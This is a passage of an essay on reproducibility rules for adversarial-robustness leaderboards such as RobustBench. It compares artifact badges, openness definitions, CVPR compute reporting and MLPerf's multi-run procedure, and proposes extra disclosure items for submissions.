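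Two repositories in the sample, for "free" adversarial training and YOPO, contain methods that reduce the computation adversarial training needs. Both include training code but no trained model, whereas RobustBench requires a trained model but not training code. This suggests that groups working on robustness do not always find training code harder to share than trained models.

Princeton University hosts the REFORMS checklist for scientists who use machine learning in other fields. It calls for a script that reproduces every result in the paper and an estimate of how long this takes. REFORMS acknowledges that this standard is hard to meet, for example when the analysis runs on a university computing cluster.

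### The closure of Papers with Code

Besides publishing a checklist, Papers with Code linked papers to their code and maintained more than 4,000 leaderboards, so a reader could go from a result to the paper and then to a repository. Meta, whose AI division had taken over the site in December 2019, closed it in July 2025, and the address began to redirect to GitHub. Copies of the site's data survive, but not the public index that volunteers corrected and extended.

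The closure made code harder to find, but the repositories are still available. RobustBench's own tables do not show which entries have training code, and readers who want to know now have one fewer place to look. The 2026 NeurIPS template still directs authors to the closed site for information about dataset licences.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, provides a table of ICML 2026 papers, accompanied by its *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors*. The table has separate columns for code, models and data, which is more informative than a single link. However, the code column does not distinguish training code from evaluation code, and the table covers papers from one conference, not a ranking of results.

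### Having someone else run the code

Computer-security conferences go a step further and ask volunteers to examine what authors release. This process is called artifact evaluation, where an artifact can be code, data, a trained model or anything else behind the results. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computer-science conferences, defines several badges for papers that pass:

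- **Artifacts Available** means that the authors have put their material in a permanent public archive. It need not be complete, and nobody has to have tested it.
- **Artifacts Evaluated** means that reviewers found the material documented, complete as far as possible, and able to run. A higher version of the badge requires material good enough for others to build on.
- **Results Reproduced** means that other people obtained the main results using at least some of the authors' material.
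- **Results Replicated** means that other people obtained the main results without the authors' material, which is what reimplementation does.

The badges are optional, and reviewers usually award them after a paper has been accepted. USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, made sharing artifacts the default in 2025. Authors have to justify withholding them, and a committee checks that the promised artifacts are available. The more demanding evaluations remain voluntary.

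For a robustness paper, the value of the "Results Reproduced" badge depends on what the reviewers ran. A paper could earn the badge if reviewers loaded the checkpoint and ran AutoAttack, which would only repeat RobustBench's test. Retraining a large network would take far longer than a volunteer normally has. Even retraining might not expose a missing half point, because ACM allows results to differ within a tolerance suited to the field, as long as the main claims hold. The badge also covers only the code as it was when reviewed, and Olszewski and colleagues found that some code stops working after reviewers approve it.

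Another approach is to reward people who check results. For 2026, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* turns a long-running challenge into an official conference track. It accepts confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce, after review by the journal TMLR. This could give a group in Debenedetti and colleagues' position a reason to publish a failed rebuild as its own paper instead of as a section of another. But submissions must cover papers published since 2025, and the newest models on RobustBench date from 2024, so the track excludes most of the leaderboard. NeurIPS strongly recommends but does not require that replicators share their own code.

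### Definitions of an open model

*The Model Openness Framework* (White et al., 2024) defines three classes of release for developers who want to call a model open. The lowest covers the architecture, the final weights and documentation. The middle class adds the code for training, testing and running the model. The highest also includes the training data and intermediate checkpoints, which would help outsiders see where a retrained model starts to diverge from the original.

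A RobustBench entry with public weights but no training code could reach only the framework's lowest class, so the classification would show a difference that the leaderboard does not record. But developers mostly classify their own models, and a high class shows how much they released, not whether it produces the published score.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. A system qualifies only if its developers release the weights and the complete code used to train and run it, including the settings. The definition also lists hyperparameter search code, which would show how a group looked for good settings, but not the score of every run.

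The definition is more lenient about data, since developers who cannot share some of their training data may instead describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This standard is hard to apply in robustness research, because two sets of web photographs that fit the same description might still produce noticeably different scores. The definition would at least require developers to disclose that part of the data was missing.

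Neither document binds a leaderboard entrant. A group that does not call its model open has no reason to follow them.

### Reporting computation and unsuccessful runs

Most of these rules would not catch a score chosen from many runs. To make this selection visible, several proposals would have authors report the computation or the number of experiments behind a result.

Dodge and colleagues, who proposed plotting expected performance against the number of runs, also listed details that papers should report, including the range searched for each setting, the number of search trials, and how the winning trial was chosen. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, asked authors similar questions in 2020. A group following this list would have had to disclose that the 64.0% model in the first section's hypothetical leaderboard entry was the best of five.

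In 2026, the computer-vision conference CVPR made every author submit a form about computation. The compulsory parts describe the hardware and take about five minutes. In the optional parts, authors can report three further things:

- the computation needed to train and evaluate the final model and the strongest baseline, which takes another 10 to 15 minutes to fill in;
- the total for the whole project, including failed attempts;
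- anonymised training logs.

CVPR offers awards to authors who complete the optional parts. Authors who prefer not to report computational data can explain why, and CVPR lists proprietary constraints and competitive considerations among the possible reasons.

Total computation is a useful clue to selection. If one training run takes 16 machine-days and the project used 800, the group could have trained as many as 50 full-sized networks. The total would not show how many of those runs used the submitted pipeline, since the group may have spent most of the time on other ideas. But it would give readers more reason for caution than a total of 20 machine-days.

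CVPR's readers do not get this information. A separate committee analyses the forms and publishes only aggregated results, and the organisers delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. This privacy probably makes authors more willing to answer, but it also means the published results can't reveal problems in a particular paper.

Those aggregated results may still be informative. In the attendee newsletter *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, mlhonk reports that acceptance correlated strongly with the number of GPUs, and suggests that running more experiments raises the chance that one works. This evidence is second-hand, and groups with many GPUs probably differ in other ways, such as more experienced staff. But if the explanation is right, some of their advantage comes from having more attempts to choose from.

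### A benchmark that publishes the training code

MLPerf Training shows that a benchmark can require training code and still attract large companies. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs it to measure how quickly a computer system can train a model to a fixed level of quality. Most entrants are chip makers and data centre operators, which have strong commercial reasons to look good.

MLCommons publishes each entrant's code and training logs with the results. In the main division, entrants must train an equivalent model on the same data and may change only certain settings. Before publication, entrants examine each other's submissions and can object to them. These reviewers understand the code and, as competitors, would benefit from finding a violation.

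The rules also reduce the benefit of a lucky run. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson et al., 2020) describes the original procedure, which required five runs for image tasks and ten for the others. The organisers dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest.

This procedure would change the score of the invented entry. Without the lowest and the highest of its five runs, the average is

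$$\frac{62.9 + 63.0 + 63.2}{3} \approx 63.0\% ,$$

a full point below the score that the group submitted. The group could still train several sets of five and submit the best set, but it would gain less from doing so, because averages vary less than single runs.

Following MLPerf's rules would take a lot of computation. Five training runs of the network that ranked fifth on RobustBench in April 2026 would take more than 400 days on a machine with four V100 GPUs. A university group that can afford only one run would have to leave the leaderboard or submit a smaller network. It is also easier for MLPerf to require training code, because it measures the training itself and could hardly work without the code, whereas RobustBench can measure a finished network without it.

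No recent proposal for robustness research goes nearly as far. Schwinn and colleagues advise researchers to choose reproducible work with open models, but they don't make it a condition of entry to a leaderboard.

### Which rule exposes which failure

The table below assumes that entrants follow each rule completely and honestly, including its optional parts. "Yes" means the rule would let someone find the failure if they looked. The marks are judgements based on the wording of the rules, since nobody has tested the rules on the same set of entries.

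| Rule | Score too high | Missing setting | Unavailable data | Best of many runs | Cost to entrants | Cost to organisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobustBench's present rules | Yes, for most architectures | No | Partly, through the "extra data" label | No | Sending a checkpoint | About 12 GPU-hours to test a WRN-28-10 |
| Carlini and colleagues' advice | Yes | Only if the code includes training | Only if the code includes training | No | Preparing code, a guide and a script | None |
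| NeurIPS checklist | No | Partly, if the paper's list is complete | Yes | Partly, through the question on total computation | Short written answers | Some of the reviewers' time |
| ML Code Completeness Checklist | Yes | Yes | Partly, when someone tries to run the code | No | Preparing training and evaluation code | None |
| "Results Reproduced" badge | Yes | Only if reviewers retrain | Only if reviewers retrain | No | Packaging the code and answering questions | Volunteers' time and hardware |
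| Model Openness Framework, highest class | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Releasing everything, including data | Little, since developers classify themselves |
| *Open Source AI Definition* | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the required description | Partly, through the search code | Releasing weights and all code | Little |
| CVPR's form, all parts | No | Partly, through the logs | No | Partly, but only the committee sees it | Upwards of 15 minutes, plus preparing logs | A separate committee |
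| MLPerf Training's rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Several full training runs | Running a review among competitors |

Only MLPerf's rules address all four failures well, but their cost would exclude many of the groups that enter robustness leaderboards. The other rows of the table suggest a cheaper combination. The scheme that follows is an inference from them, and no one has proposed or tried it.

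RobustBench could keep its present test, which already deals with most inflated scores, and add three items to the submission form. The first would be a link to the training code, however untidy, with the saved settings file. The second would be a list of all training data, with either a link to each part or a reason it is missing. The third would be the number of times the group trained the submitted pipeline, with the score of every run. An entrant who has already done the work would need to upload some files and copy numbers from logs. The maintainers would have to check that the links work and that the code includes training.

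Leaderboards could label entries by whether they disclose these items instead of requiring them for entry. RobustBench already marks entries as "unverified" when the checkpoint is missing, and it could mark a missing pipeline too. With a label, the maintainers could have ranked DeepMind's October 2020 network at once instead of waiting for the code, and readers would have known that outsiders could not yet retrain it.

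The run scores would be the weakest part, because a group could leave out some runs and the maintainers could not realistically retrain every entry to check. Based on operation counts, testing a WRN-70-16 with AutoAttack takes very roughly 90 GPU-hours on V100s, while training the fifth-ranked network would take about 7,700. With the code public, however, a volunteer could train a small network several times with the same pipeline and see whether the claimed improvement appears at all.
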